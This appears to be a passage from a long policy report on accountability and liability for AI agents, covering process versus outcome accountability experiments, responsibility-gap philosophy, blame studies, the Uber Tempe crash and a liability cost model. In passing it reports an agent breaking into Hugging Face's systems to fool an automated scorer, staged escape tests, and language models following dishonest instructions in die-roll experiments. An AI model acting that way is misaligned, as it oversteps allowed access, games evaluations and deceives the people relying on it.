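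A smaller gap between the predicted and actual scores meant a more accurate prediction. Students who expected to explain their strategy predicted more accurately in the simple version, but there was no reliable difference in the complex version. A second experiment, with 87 students and scores from 0 to 10, produced the same pattern. In its simple version, the typical error was 2.46 under process accountability, about 10% lower than the 2.73 under outcome accountability. The students who benefited were those who scored low on a test of analytical reasoning.

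De Langhe and colleagues think that people who must explain themselves look for rules they can put into words, such as "blue phones sell better". Such a rule works only if being blue always helps. In the complex version, remembering similar phones is more useful, and having to explain a strategy doesn't seem to improve that kind of memory.

These experiments had no group without accountability, so they can't show whether explaining helped or being judged on results hurt. In the complex version, outcome accountability did not lead to better performance than process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a research review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), goes too far in saying that outcome accountability improved performance there.

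The advantage in simple tasks may also be smaller than it first appeared. When Sluga repeated the simple version with students from the same pool, the effect was about half the original size and the evidence much weaker. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) found no benefit. Participants (144 in a complex task and 110 in a simple one) estimated from pictures how poisonous bugs were. Some had to justify a few of their estimates, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. In the final test of the simple task, the typical error of those who had to justify estimates was 6.2 on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.8 for those who never had to, which is no evidence of a real difference.

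Participants in that study also earned money for accurate estimates. The study therefore tested what justification adds when people already have a reason to care about the result, which is closer to most employees' situation.

### Ten months of forecasting

Most of this research took place in single sessions, but *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,850 volunteers through a forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date, and could revise their answers until each question closed.

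Everyone first took a 90-minute course on good forecasting practice, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to process accountability, outcome accountability or a hybrid. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

Forecasters in the process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and including links in written explanations. The other half came from ratings of those explanations by forecasters outside the experiment. The outcome group received an accuracy score whenever a question closed. The hybrid group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

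The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. They also showed the explanations to other forecasters and recorded how often a reader changed a forecast as a result.

| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
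|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Process and outcome | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The outcome group's score was 16% better than the process group's. The difference was just under a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual standards of psychology. It was smaller still when forecasters were compared individually, and one of the two accuracy measures showed no reliable overall difference. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones.

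Process accountability instead made forecasters' explanations more persuasive. In every group, about 85% of the changes that readers made brought them closer to the truth. The hybrid group kept most of the advantage in persuasiveness, and its individual members were about as accurate as those in the outcome group.

A comparison group with no accountability did far worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for a matching group held accountable for outcomes. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the no-accountability group in the same way. Its members also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably mattered little, since untrained forecasters did as well as trained ones under outcome accountability, but the lack of feedback could explain much of the gap.

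Differences in feedback also complicate the main comparison. The outcome group received about three accuracy scores a month. The process group learned how events had turned out but did not see its accuracy scores until the tournament ended. Some of the outcome group's advantage may therefore come from better information rather than the pressure to be right. More people also dropped out under process accountability (22% of those working alone, compared with 14% under outcome accountability).

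In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the most reason to use them, did worst. A practice can therefore be common among people who do good work without improving the work of everyone who is rewarded for it, which should worry anyone who measures safety by counting good practices. Deliberate padding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers did not tell forecasters exactly which practices counted.

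### Rigid conformity and reckless deviation

When conditions change, people can stick too closely to the rules or stray too far from them. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) studied how the two kinds of accountability affect these errors. Their participants learned to make predictions from several clues, as in the phone experiments. According to Sluga, outcome accountability led to better performance when the process group was judged on following a specific standard that did not suit the task. Someone judged only on following a rule has little reason to check whether it still works.

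Accountability for results can cause the opposite error. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants looked at three of a student's grades and guessed whether the student had graduated with honours. The researchers gave them a rule, which was to guess "honours" if at least two of the grades were As, and told them it would be right 70% of the time. People whose evaluation and pay depended on accuracy were more likely to abandon the rule, and did worse than the others. They may have found it hard to accept a method they knew would fail 30% of the time.

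Freedom to depart from the rules is more useful when the situation changes. Chang and colleagues cite a 1999 flight-simulator experiment in which pilots accountable for outcomes improvised better when conditions changed than pilots accountable for process.

Managers may reinforce these tendencies through the people they favour. In *Systemic incongruity*, Patil (2014) found that working supervisors who combined collectivist values with process accountability preferred employees who conformed, while those who combined individualist values with outcome accountability preferred employees who deviated. Supervisors whose values conflicted with the accountability system had no clear preference.

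### Why the results differ

Feedback is part of the explanation. People judged on results know they should do better but not how, so they need time and information to find out. The forecasters had ten months and regularly learned the answers to the questions they had forecast.

Feedback can't explain everything, because the students in the phone experiments also saw the correct score after every prediction. But in the simple version, the best procedure never changed, and students could discover it and put it into words. Nobody knew the best way to forecast world events, and a method that worked for elections could fail for an epidemic. Process accountability seems to work best when a good procedure exists and stays good, while outcome accountability seems more useful when people must keep searching for one.

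The meaning of process also varies across the experiments. In most laboratory studies, participants don't know which procedure the evaluator prefers, so the safest course is to weigh all the evidence and prepare for any objection. Organisations usually tell their staff what the approved procedure is. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock warn that staff can then defend themselves most easily by following that procedure, even if it is a poor one.

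They also suggest that the prospect of an interview, rather than process accountability itself, may explain the results. Participants under process accountability often expected an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel that the researchers respected their views. Those under outcome accountability often received only a score or a bonus. Nobody has shown that this difference accounts for the results, but it is a reason not to treat the average laboratory finding as a general rule for managers.

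### What carries over to people who oversee agents

The bank employee who confirms 400 of an agent's loan recommendations a day is somewhat like the participants in these experiments. She makes many similar judgments alone, and somebody could either ask her to explain them or tell her how often she was right.

The bank could pick five of her decisions at random each day and ask for her reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest that this might not make her more accurate. Her explanations could still help her colleagues, as the forecasters' explanations helped their readers. Asking for them might also show her manager that she has too little time to form a reason.

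If the bank also tested her with planted errors and told her each evening how many she had caught, she would get frequent results like those the forecasters learned from. Combining the planted errors with the request for reasons would resemble the hybrid system, which looks like the best choice for this job on present evidence. The bank would have to keep changing the errors, or she would learn to spot only the kind it planted.

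The experiments provide evidence that people think better when they must defend their reasoning. That evidence does not support a rule that only requires people to show that a control ran, which is much less demanding. The refund marketplace, for example, could produce a complete log without anyone having to defend its $200 limit. A regulator that wanted the better thinking seen in the experiments would ask the marketplace to defend the limit before anything went wrong.

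Sluga's review of the wider research concludes that people think more self-critically if they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. If they are asked to justify themselves only afterwards, they tend to defend what they have already done. If they know what the listener wants to hear, they shift their position towards it. At OpenAI, staff who had to justify stopping a test to executives reportedly concerned about release dates would have known which answer the executives wanted. It would be better for them to answer to a reviewer with no stake in the release date.

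Another experiment is relevant to OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July. In 1992, Simonson and Staw found that people accountable for their decision process put fewer additional resources into a failing project than people accountable for its outcome. A later attempt to reproduce the result failed, which weakens it as a reason to judge a team on how it decides whether to restart.

Rare, severe harm is the hardest case to judge from these studies. A team that tests dangerous agents might go years without a breach, so judging it on breaches would teach it almost nothing and would reward careless people who had been lucky. Process accountability is the better choice here, even though nobody knows the best procedure and new models keep changing the task. The team would risk following rules written for an earlier model, but a company could reduce that risk by treating near misses as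 results. For example, it could judge the team on how many staged escapes it stopped, or on whether it recognised a real warning like the alert of 27 June.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about companies than about the people who work for them. The forecasters could not buy a second monitoring system or delay a product, and they did not have to weigh the cost of a precaution against harm to a stranger. The results therefore can't show whether the CLAIM Act would lead developers to spend more on safety. They are more useful to a developer that already wants its staff to catch problems and has to decide how to judge the staff's work.

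The participants were held accountable for their procedure, their results or both, but never for the quality of the guidelines or the time available, which the researchers had set. At the bank, the overseer could likewise be held accountable for her reasons and the errors she missed. Unless the bank also questions whoever set her caseload, nobody will be accountable for whether it allowed her to do the job well.

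## Experiments and arguments on how blame spreads

If the bank's overseer misses an error because she has 72 seconds for each decision, people might blame her, whoever set her caseload, the agent's developer or nobody. Philosophers disagree about who deserves blame when the machine chose the harmful action. Economists and psychologists have measured whom people actually blame or punish, who are not always the people who deserve it.

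### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some harms. On his view, we can fairly hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what to expect, which gives her control and makes her responsible for normal use. If a candle used properly burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

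A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to traffic and one day makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the system had changed its own settings, and nobody in the building had told the system to cause it. Nor is the delay a manufacturing fault, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, and so it must find a way to deal with harms for which nobody had enough control to be held responsible.

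Unlike the lift, many current agents run on a model that does not change while they work, but they are still hard to predict, so the argument applies to them too. One weakness of the argument is that Matthias looks mainly at the moment when the machine acts. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising their dangers. Several of his critics base their arguments on earlier decisions of this kind.

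### Replies to Matthias

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, reject the premise that responsibility requires control once events are under way. They describe a driver with epilepsy who knows she might have a seizure, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during one. She could not control the car, but few people would excuse her, because she knowingly took the risk. Similarly, people who decide to use an autonomous machine are responsible for the kinds of harm they should have foreseen, even if they could not have predicted the particular accident. Being responsible here means that punishment or disapproval could be fair, not that it must follow.

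By this standard the refund marketplace is responsible for the $342,000, because a company that pays claims based on photographs should expect some fakes. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly it is described, as with undiscoverable defects under the EU's product liability rules. By 2026 a developer could foresee that an agent might break into a stranger's computers, but could hardly foresee that it would pick Hugging Face to fool an automated scorer.

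The epilepsy example is also easier to judge than most real cases, because the driver probably should not have driven. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic agent because it makes fewer mistakes than doctors also knowingly accepts a risk, but blaming the hospital for the remaining mistakes seems harsh.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener rejects the assumption that responsibility means being open to blame, which lets him deal with the hospital case. He holds that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if she did nothing wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The driver owes the parents an account of what he did and an assurance that he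 took care.

If the lorry drives itself, its engineers, testers, safety consultants and user may all owe such an account. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many. Each of them can avoid blame by proving due diligence, but still has to answer for the harm. The marketplace's sellers might therefore get an explanation and perhaps an apology, but not their money. An explanation would still be worth having, as would one for OpenAI's decision to let the June test continue.

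Kiener's rule covers only people who helped cause the harm. In one of his examples, an engineer builds a backup system that would have crashed a car if another fault had not done so first, and she does not have to answer for the crash. An auditor would still report her backup as a weakness, so control accountability covers more than moral responsibility here.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there is a responsibility gap. They reject the premise that blame must be appropriate whenever a machine does harm. They argue that some harms are blameless and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. For them, the main question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable, which people can ask before any harm occurs.

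In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) take the worry more seriously. They distinguish four gaps, some of which large bureaucracies produced long before AI, and reject the idea that these are one new problem caused by machines that learn.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | An avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted |
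| Moral accountability | People able to explain their own decisions to others | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain public decisions to citizens | A welfare office that relies on a private contractor's software |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and can and want to do it | A manager who believes that her product's side effects are not her concern |

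The last of these is closest to an incentive gap, and it can exist even when many people would deserve blame afterwards. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the gaps are connected, because if people can regularly avoid blame, they have less reason to be careful and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise other philosophers for dismissing the problem of responsibility gaps too quickly. Simpson and Müller had compared AI to bridges, which society accepts will occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable. But engineers broadly know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people still dispute what it means for AI. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility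 gap.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing and described three further barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

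Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate the problem with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had not checked them, and the ship's designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much responsibility each had. In the cases that worry Matthias, by contrast, even a perfect investigation would not find anyone who was responsible.

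Much of what went wrong at OpenAI resembles the ferry case, because different teams each knew some of the facts. A good investigator with access to the staff could probably say who should have told whom.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that investigators can hold individuals responsible more often than they usually do. He asks whether a person's acts or omissions helped cause the result, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same, because if it excused one person, it would excuse everyone. An executive can't plead ignorance of a particular mistake if she should have known mistakes of that kind were likely.

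Even so, the faults of all the individuals may add up to far less than the damage. Thompson therefore proposes appointing named overseers after a failure to watch for structural defects in the organisation and to correct them or recommend changes. If the overseers neglected this job, everyone would know whom to blame for the next disaster. He admits that the job is hard to fill, because the people who know an organisation best are often less independent of their colleagues there.

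Blame can also spread for a technical reason, because companies often assemble agents from parts made by others. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that each part can pass its own safety review while the combination breaks the rules. They propose measuring each party's contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability of the harm if that party's decisions were removed.

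Suppose one add-on lets an agent read customer files and another lets it post on a public website. Together they create a 40% chance of a leak, but if either is missing, the chance is zero. Each maker's contribution is then 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. Under the proposal, a contribution counts towards responsibility only if the maker could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If neither could, all the responsibility passes to whatever institution had the power to address the risk, for example by testing combinations before allowing them. The shares of responsibility always add up to 1 on paper, but in practice this requires that such an institution exists.

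### Delegating to people and to machines

The experiments begin with people delegating to other people. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put participants in groups of four. One player could give everyone 5 points, give himself and a second player 9 each and the other two 1 each, or let the second player choose between these splits. Afterwards, one of the two who had no say could pay to take points away from the others.

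When the first player chose the unfair split himself, he received most of the punishment. When he delegated the decision and the second player chose the unfair split, the punishment fell mainly on the second player, even though the first gained just as much. First players seemed to understand this advantage, since more than half delegated when punishment was possible, compared with about one in six when it was not.

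*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) examines a subtler advantage of delegation: people can benefit from a selfish decision without making it themselves. In three experiments, participants repeatedly decided how much of $10 to share with a stranger, or hired another participant to decide for them. The agents competed for clients, so those with a record of sharing little attracted business. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

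Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) replaced the human agent with a machine in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, and to about half when they chose examples for it to learn from. When they only set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% stayed honest.

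In other experiments in the series, participants gave written instructions to human agents or to language models. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human agents did, although participants did not always ask the models for more cheating than they asked of humans. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

The die-roll results are worrying for any rule that depends on finding a dishonest person. Somebody who moves a setting towards profit has not told the machine to lie, and may not have fully admitted to himself that he wants it to. UK prosecutors could find it very hard to prove fraud from such a setting. However, these experiments had small stakes and no identifiable victim, so they may overstate how many managers would do the same to real customers.

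### Dividing blame between user, AI and developer

People blame software even though punishing it, unlike taking points from a human delegate, achieves little. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments in Britain and the United States using a story about an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not force them to blame another less.

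In the basic version, the user only asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack. Other versions varied who chose the goal and the method, or had the AI give the instruction and a person do the hacking.

| Version of the story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person orders the hacking and the AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| The person asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
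| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the person does it | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

Participants' blame of the user fell from 87 to 50 when his instruction became vague. Köbis and colleagues found that vague goals produced the most cheating, so the kind of instruction that leads to the most cheating may also lead to less blame for the person who gives it. However, the two results come from different situations. The user in the hacking story had an innocent aim, and participants might blame him more if they thought he had been vague on purpose.

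People also held humans to a higher standard. A person who chose to hack received a blame rating of 94, against 74 for an AI that made the same choice.

In the fourth experiment, with about 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado added the developer. In one version, a malicious user ordered the hacking. The developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the user asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially the user who had asked only for money, but barely changed their ratings of the AI.

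People judged the developer who ran tests and ignored them about the same as the one who ran none. They may give little credit for a control that nobody acted on, but the user's instructions also differed between the versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running tests. More importantly, the developer was at fault in both versions, so the experiment didn't test how people judge a developer whose controls all worked. That is the case Matthias and his critics disagree about.

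The last experiment kept the user's conduct the same but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user only asked for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28, while the model received 70 and the tool 79. If jurors or journalists react the same way, a company could reduce its blame by describing its agent as a chain of separate products. One invented story can't establish that, and online survey respondents may judge differently from jurors who have heard a week of evidence.

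### The moral crumple zone and the Uber crash

In these stories the user was far from the harmful act. An operator who sits beside the machine is more exposed to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human similarly absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over it, and this protects the system and its maker.

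An article on AIhub adds that such operators correct errors every day before they cause harm, but this work goes unnoticed and the machine gets the credit for being reliable. The same could happen to the overseers required by the EU AI Act, whose successes may be mistaken for the agent's.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is the best-known test of the idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

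The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in November 2019. It gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found serious faults in Uber's controls:

- The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
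- Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving.
- To avoid false alarms, Uber's software held back emergency braking for one second after detecting a likely collision.
- Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months earlier.
- Cameras recorded the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

The investigators blamed these faults partly on an inadequate safety culture and also criticised Arizona's lack of oversight. Uber relied on one person to stay alert through hours in which she usually had nothing to do. People are bad at this, and the investigators faulted Uber for not dealing with it adequately. An auditor might have found that the human control existed, but would have had good reason to doubt its design.

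Prosecutors saw the case differently. In March 2019, eight months before the safety board's report, an Arizona county attorney said there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez had a clear duty and could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. She had more control than the people Elish mainly has in mind, so she was not simply a scapegoat. The better criticism is that the blame stopped with her. Somebody at Uber decided that one driver was enough, and by Thompson's standard that person should have known that a lone driver was likely to lose concentration.

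### How a split can move blame or leave a gap

Uber's decision suggests what may happen when an organisation makes different people accountable for controls and for outcomes. Suppose the refund marketplace's head of customer service, who answers for losses, has heard about fake photographs for months, but the compliance officer, who answers for the controls, has not. By Thompson's tests, both have a fair excuse for the missing cap on total payments, the compliance officer because he didn't know about the fakes, and the head of customer service because she couldn't change the limits, provided she tried to warn somebody.

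The split has left both people blameless, but moral blame falls on whoever divided the jobs, who could have foreseen that warnings would not reach the person with the power to act on them. An investigation that starts from the two job descriptions may never identify whoever divided the jobs, which makes the case look like a responsibility gap. A real gap exists only where nobody, at any level, could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm.

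Legal liability does not always match blame. Strict liability can require a company to pay damages even when it was not at fault, and a generous safe harbour can protect a company whose executives were plainly to blame.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, take this separation furthest. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Maritime law lets a court seize a ship when its owner is out of reach, and they suggest that courts could likewise seize such an agent's money. This might narrow the compensation gap, by at most what the agent had earned, without finding anyone to blame, but it would give no living person much reason to be careful.

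Incentives can differ from both blame and liability. The prosecution of Vasquez gave other safety drivers a strong reason to watch the road, but gave Uber little reason to put a second person in the car. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests within days of the crash, and when Uber resumed self-driving tests in Pittsburgh that December, it still chose to put two employees in each car. Public anger and the loss of permission to test probably influenced that decision more than criminal law did.

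### Who answered for the death in Tempe

Vasquez was held accountable in court for failing to do her job as one of the controls. Uber was held accountable for the outcome by members of Herzberg's family, with whom it settled privately within two weeks. No one was prosecuted for removing the second driver, disabling the Volvo's brakes or leaving the recordings unwatched.

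## Which splits keep a reason to prevent harm

Preventing another accident like the Tempe crash depends on who still has a reason to spend money on precautions. We can compare the laws, bills, incidents and experiments on that point.

| Case | Who answers for controls | Who answers for the outcome | What good controls excuse | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | OpenAI, so far largely on its own terms | Unsettled | Untested in court | No named person answers for letting the June run continue |
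| Delaware oversight duty | Directors and officers, to the company | The company, where other laws require it | Directors' personal liability, even if the controls failed | Controls that everyone trusted and nobody tested |
| EU AI Act | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems, once the rules apply | Nobody under the Act | Fines | Whether overseers catch errors; agents that are not high-risk |
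| EU product liability | Nobody directly | Manufacturers, to injured individuals | Very little | Lost business data and purely financial losses |
| US harassment law | The employer | The employer | Some harassment by supervisors, but never a firing or other tangible action | Whether an accepted complaints procedure works |
| UK fraud offence | Large companies, to the state | The same companies, but not to victims | The whole offence | False statements by an agent when no person was dishonest |
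| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) | Developers | Developers and operators, if at fault | Developers' liability for hacking | Harm despite reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act and SAFE AI Act (drafts) | Developers, under the SAFE AI Act | Developers, to third parties | Apparently nothing | Losses larger than the developer can pay |
| Experiments on process and outcome | Participants judged on their procedure | Participants judged on their results | Not tested | The guidelines and time limits that researchers set |
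| Blame experiments and the Tempe crash | The safety driver, in court | Uber, in a private settlement | Not tested | The decision to remove the second driver |

The cases differ most in what good controls excuse a party from. But an excuse weakens prevention only if it removes the reason to take a worthwhile precaution. A small numerical example can show when that happens, which the table can't.

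### A loss of 1,000

Suppose a firm plans to use an agent for a year, and the agent may cause a stranger a loss of 1,000 (in, say, thousands of dollars). With no precautions, the chance of this loss is 10%. A visible control, such as a spending limit with a log, costs 10 and lowers the chance to 6%. The firm can spend another 20 on care that outsiders find hard to observe, such as having its engineers look for ways around the limit and follow up odd results. This hidden care lowers the chance to 2%.

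| Precautions | Cost | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Visible control | 10 | 6% | 60 | 70 |
| Visible control and hidden care | 30 | 2% | 20 | 50 |

The expected loss is the chance of the loss multiplied by its size. The firm should take both precautions, because the hidden care costs 20 and saves 40.

The figures are invented, but the method is standard in the economics of accident law. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, defines the best level of care as the one that minimises x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident causes. In this example, x can be 0, 10 or 30, and h is 1,000.

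### What the firm pays under each rule

The firm looks only at its own costs, which depend on the liability rule.

| Rule | No precautions | Visible control | Both | The firm chooses | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100 | 70 | 50 | Both | 50 |
| Safe harbour for the visible control | 100 | 10 | 30 | Visible control | 70 |
| Strict liability, but the firm can pay only 300 | 30 | 28 | 36 | Visible control | 70 |
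| Damages cut by 30% for the visible control | 100 | 52 | 44 | Both | 50 |
| Damages cut by 60% for the visible control | 100 | 34 | 38 | Visible control | 70 |
| Negligence, and courts detect missing care half the time | 100 | 40 | 30 | Both | 50 |
| Negligence, and courts detect it a quarter of the time | 100 | 25 | 30 | Visible control | 70 |

Under strict liability, a firm with enough money pays for its precautions and for any loss. Its costs then equal everyone's combined costs, so it takes both precautions. The court only needs to observe the harm, not work out what care was possible.

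Under the safe harbour, a firm with the visible control owes nothing for the loss. Adding the hidden care would raise its costs from 10 to 30 without reducing its liability, so the firm adopts only the visible control. Victims then bear an expected loss of 60. California's SB 813 could have had the same effect if certifiers had checked only what was easy to see.

A safe harbour would not weaken care if the visible control were the only precaution worth taking. If the hidden care cost 50 instead of 20, taking both precautions would bring the total to 10 + 50 + 20 = 80, compared with 70 for the visible control alone, and the firm would be right to skip the hidden care. The case for a safe harbour therefore depends on whether the rule-maker can list nearly every precaution worth taking. Such a list is more plausible for lifts than for AI agents, because developers are still discovering the agents'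 weaknesses.

A fine for a missing control, like the fines in the EU AI Act, also gives the firm no reason to add care that the regulator can't see. But unlike a safe harbour, a fine can be combined with liability for the loss. A firm that faces both still compares 70 with 50 when it decides whether to add the hidden care.

### The firm has to expect to pay half

The hidden care lowers the chance of a loss by four percentage points, so on average it saves the firm 0.04 times what the firm would have to pay if the loss occurred. This covers the care's cost of 20 only if that payment is at least 20 ÷ 0.04 = 500, or half the loss.

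This limits how far a law can cut damages for firms with good controls without removing their reason to take the hidden care. The firm keeps that reason as long as the cut is under half. With a 30% cut, it would pay 700 for a loss. Its expected cost would be 10 + 42 = 52 with the visible control alone and 30 + 14 = 44 with both precautions, so it would take both. With a 60% cut, it would pay 400 for a loss. Its expected cost would be 34 with the visible control alone and 38 with both, so it would drop the hidden care.

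When some victims never sue, the effect on the firm is the same as a cut in damages. If only 40% of losses led to a claim, the firm would expect to pay 400 per loss, even under strict liability. The two effects combine. If 70% of losses led to a claim and the law cut damages by 30%, the firm would expect to pay 490, slightly too little to give it a reason to prevent the harm. A legislature that wants to reward good controls with lower damages should therefore be more cautious where victims rarely discover what happened to them, as with the bank's refused loan applicants.

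### When the court has to find fault

Under negligence, a firm that takes both precautions spends 30 and owes nothing. If it skips the hidden care, it is liable only when the court detects the omission. If the chance of detection is q, the firm's expected cost is 10 + 60q, which exceeds 30 when q is more than a third.

A court can therefore miss most failures to take care and still make firms careful, because a careful firm escapes liability entirely instead of only making a loss less likely. The court has to catch more of these failures if it also blames careful firms by mistake. If it blamed them for a quarter of their losses, taking both precautions would cost 30 + 5 = 35, and the court would have to detect missing care about 42% of the time.

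If the court could never detect the omission, negligence would have the same effect as the safe harbour. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror, which a court can't observe and so can't include in the standard of care. Strict liability still gives the driver a reason to check. The AI Agent Accountability Act's test of reasonable safeguards would depend heavily on what the developer's records showed.

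The same arithmetic applies to a safe harbour that depends on passing a test, such as catching planted errors. If careful firms always passed, and firms without the hidden care failed more than a third of the time and lost their protection, a firm would do better to take the care. The test would not have to be very good, but it would have to measure something that the hidden care improves.

### Whether to use the agent at all

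Suppose using the agent is worth 40 to the firm. Even with both precautions, the total cost is 50, so it would be better not to use the agent. Under strict liability, the firm would lose 10 by using the agent, so it would not use it. Under negligence, the firm spends 30 on care, owes nothing for any loss and gains 10, while strangers bear an expected loss of 20. Under the safe harbour, the firm would use any agent worth more than 10.

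Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, developed this distinction between how carefully people act and how much they do. In negligence cases, courts mostly examine care, so a company that runs a thousand agents carefully may owe nothing, even if the thousandth was hardly worth running. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk to third parties. In the example, that remaining risk is the 20 that strangers still bear.

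Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, objects to requiring that the activity be uncommon. That requirement would make strict liability for AI agents harder to obtain as more companies used them, which is when the amount of use would matter most.

Strict liability can also discourage worthwhile uses of an agent. If the agent brought another 15 in benefits to people who paid nothing for them, its total value would be 55, and using it would be worthwhile. The firm would still refuse, because it would receive 40 and pay 50. Herbosch identifies such benefits to others as one of the few distinct problems AI poses for liability law.

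### Firms that cannot pay

A firm that can pay only 300 treats a loss of 1,000 as a loss of 300. Its expected cost is 0.10 × 300 = 30 with no precautions, 10 + 18 = 28 with the visible control, and 30 + 6 = 36 with both. It therefore adopts only the visible control, although the law holds it liable for the whole loss. It would also use any agent worth more than 28, even though the total expected cost to everyone is 70.

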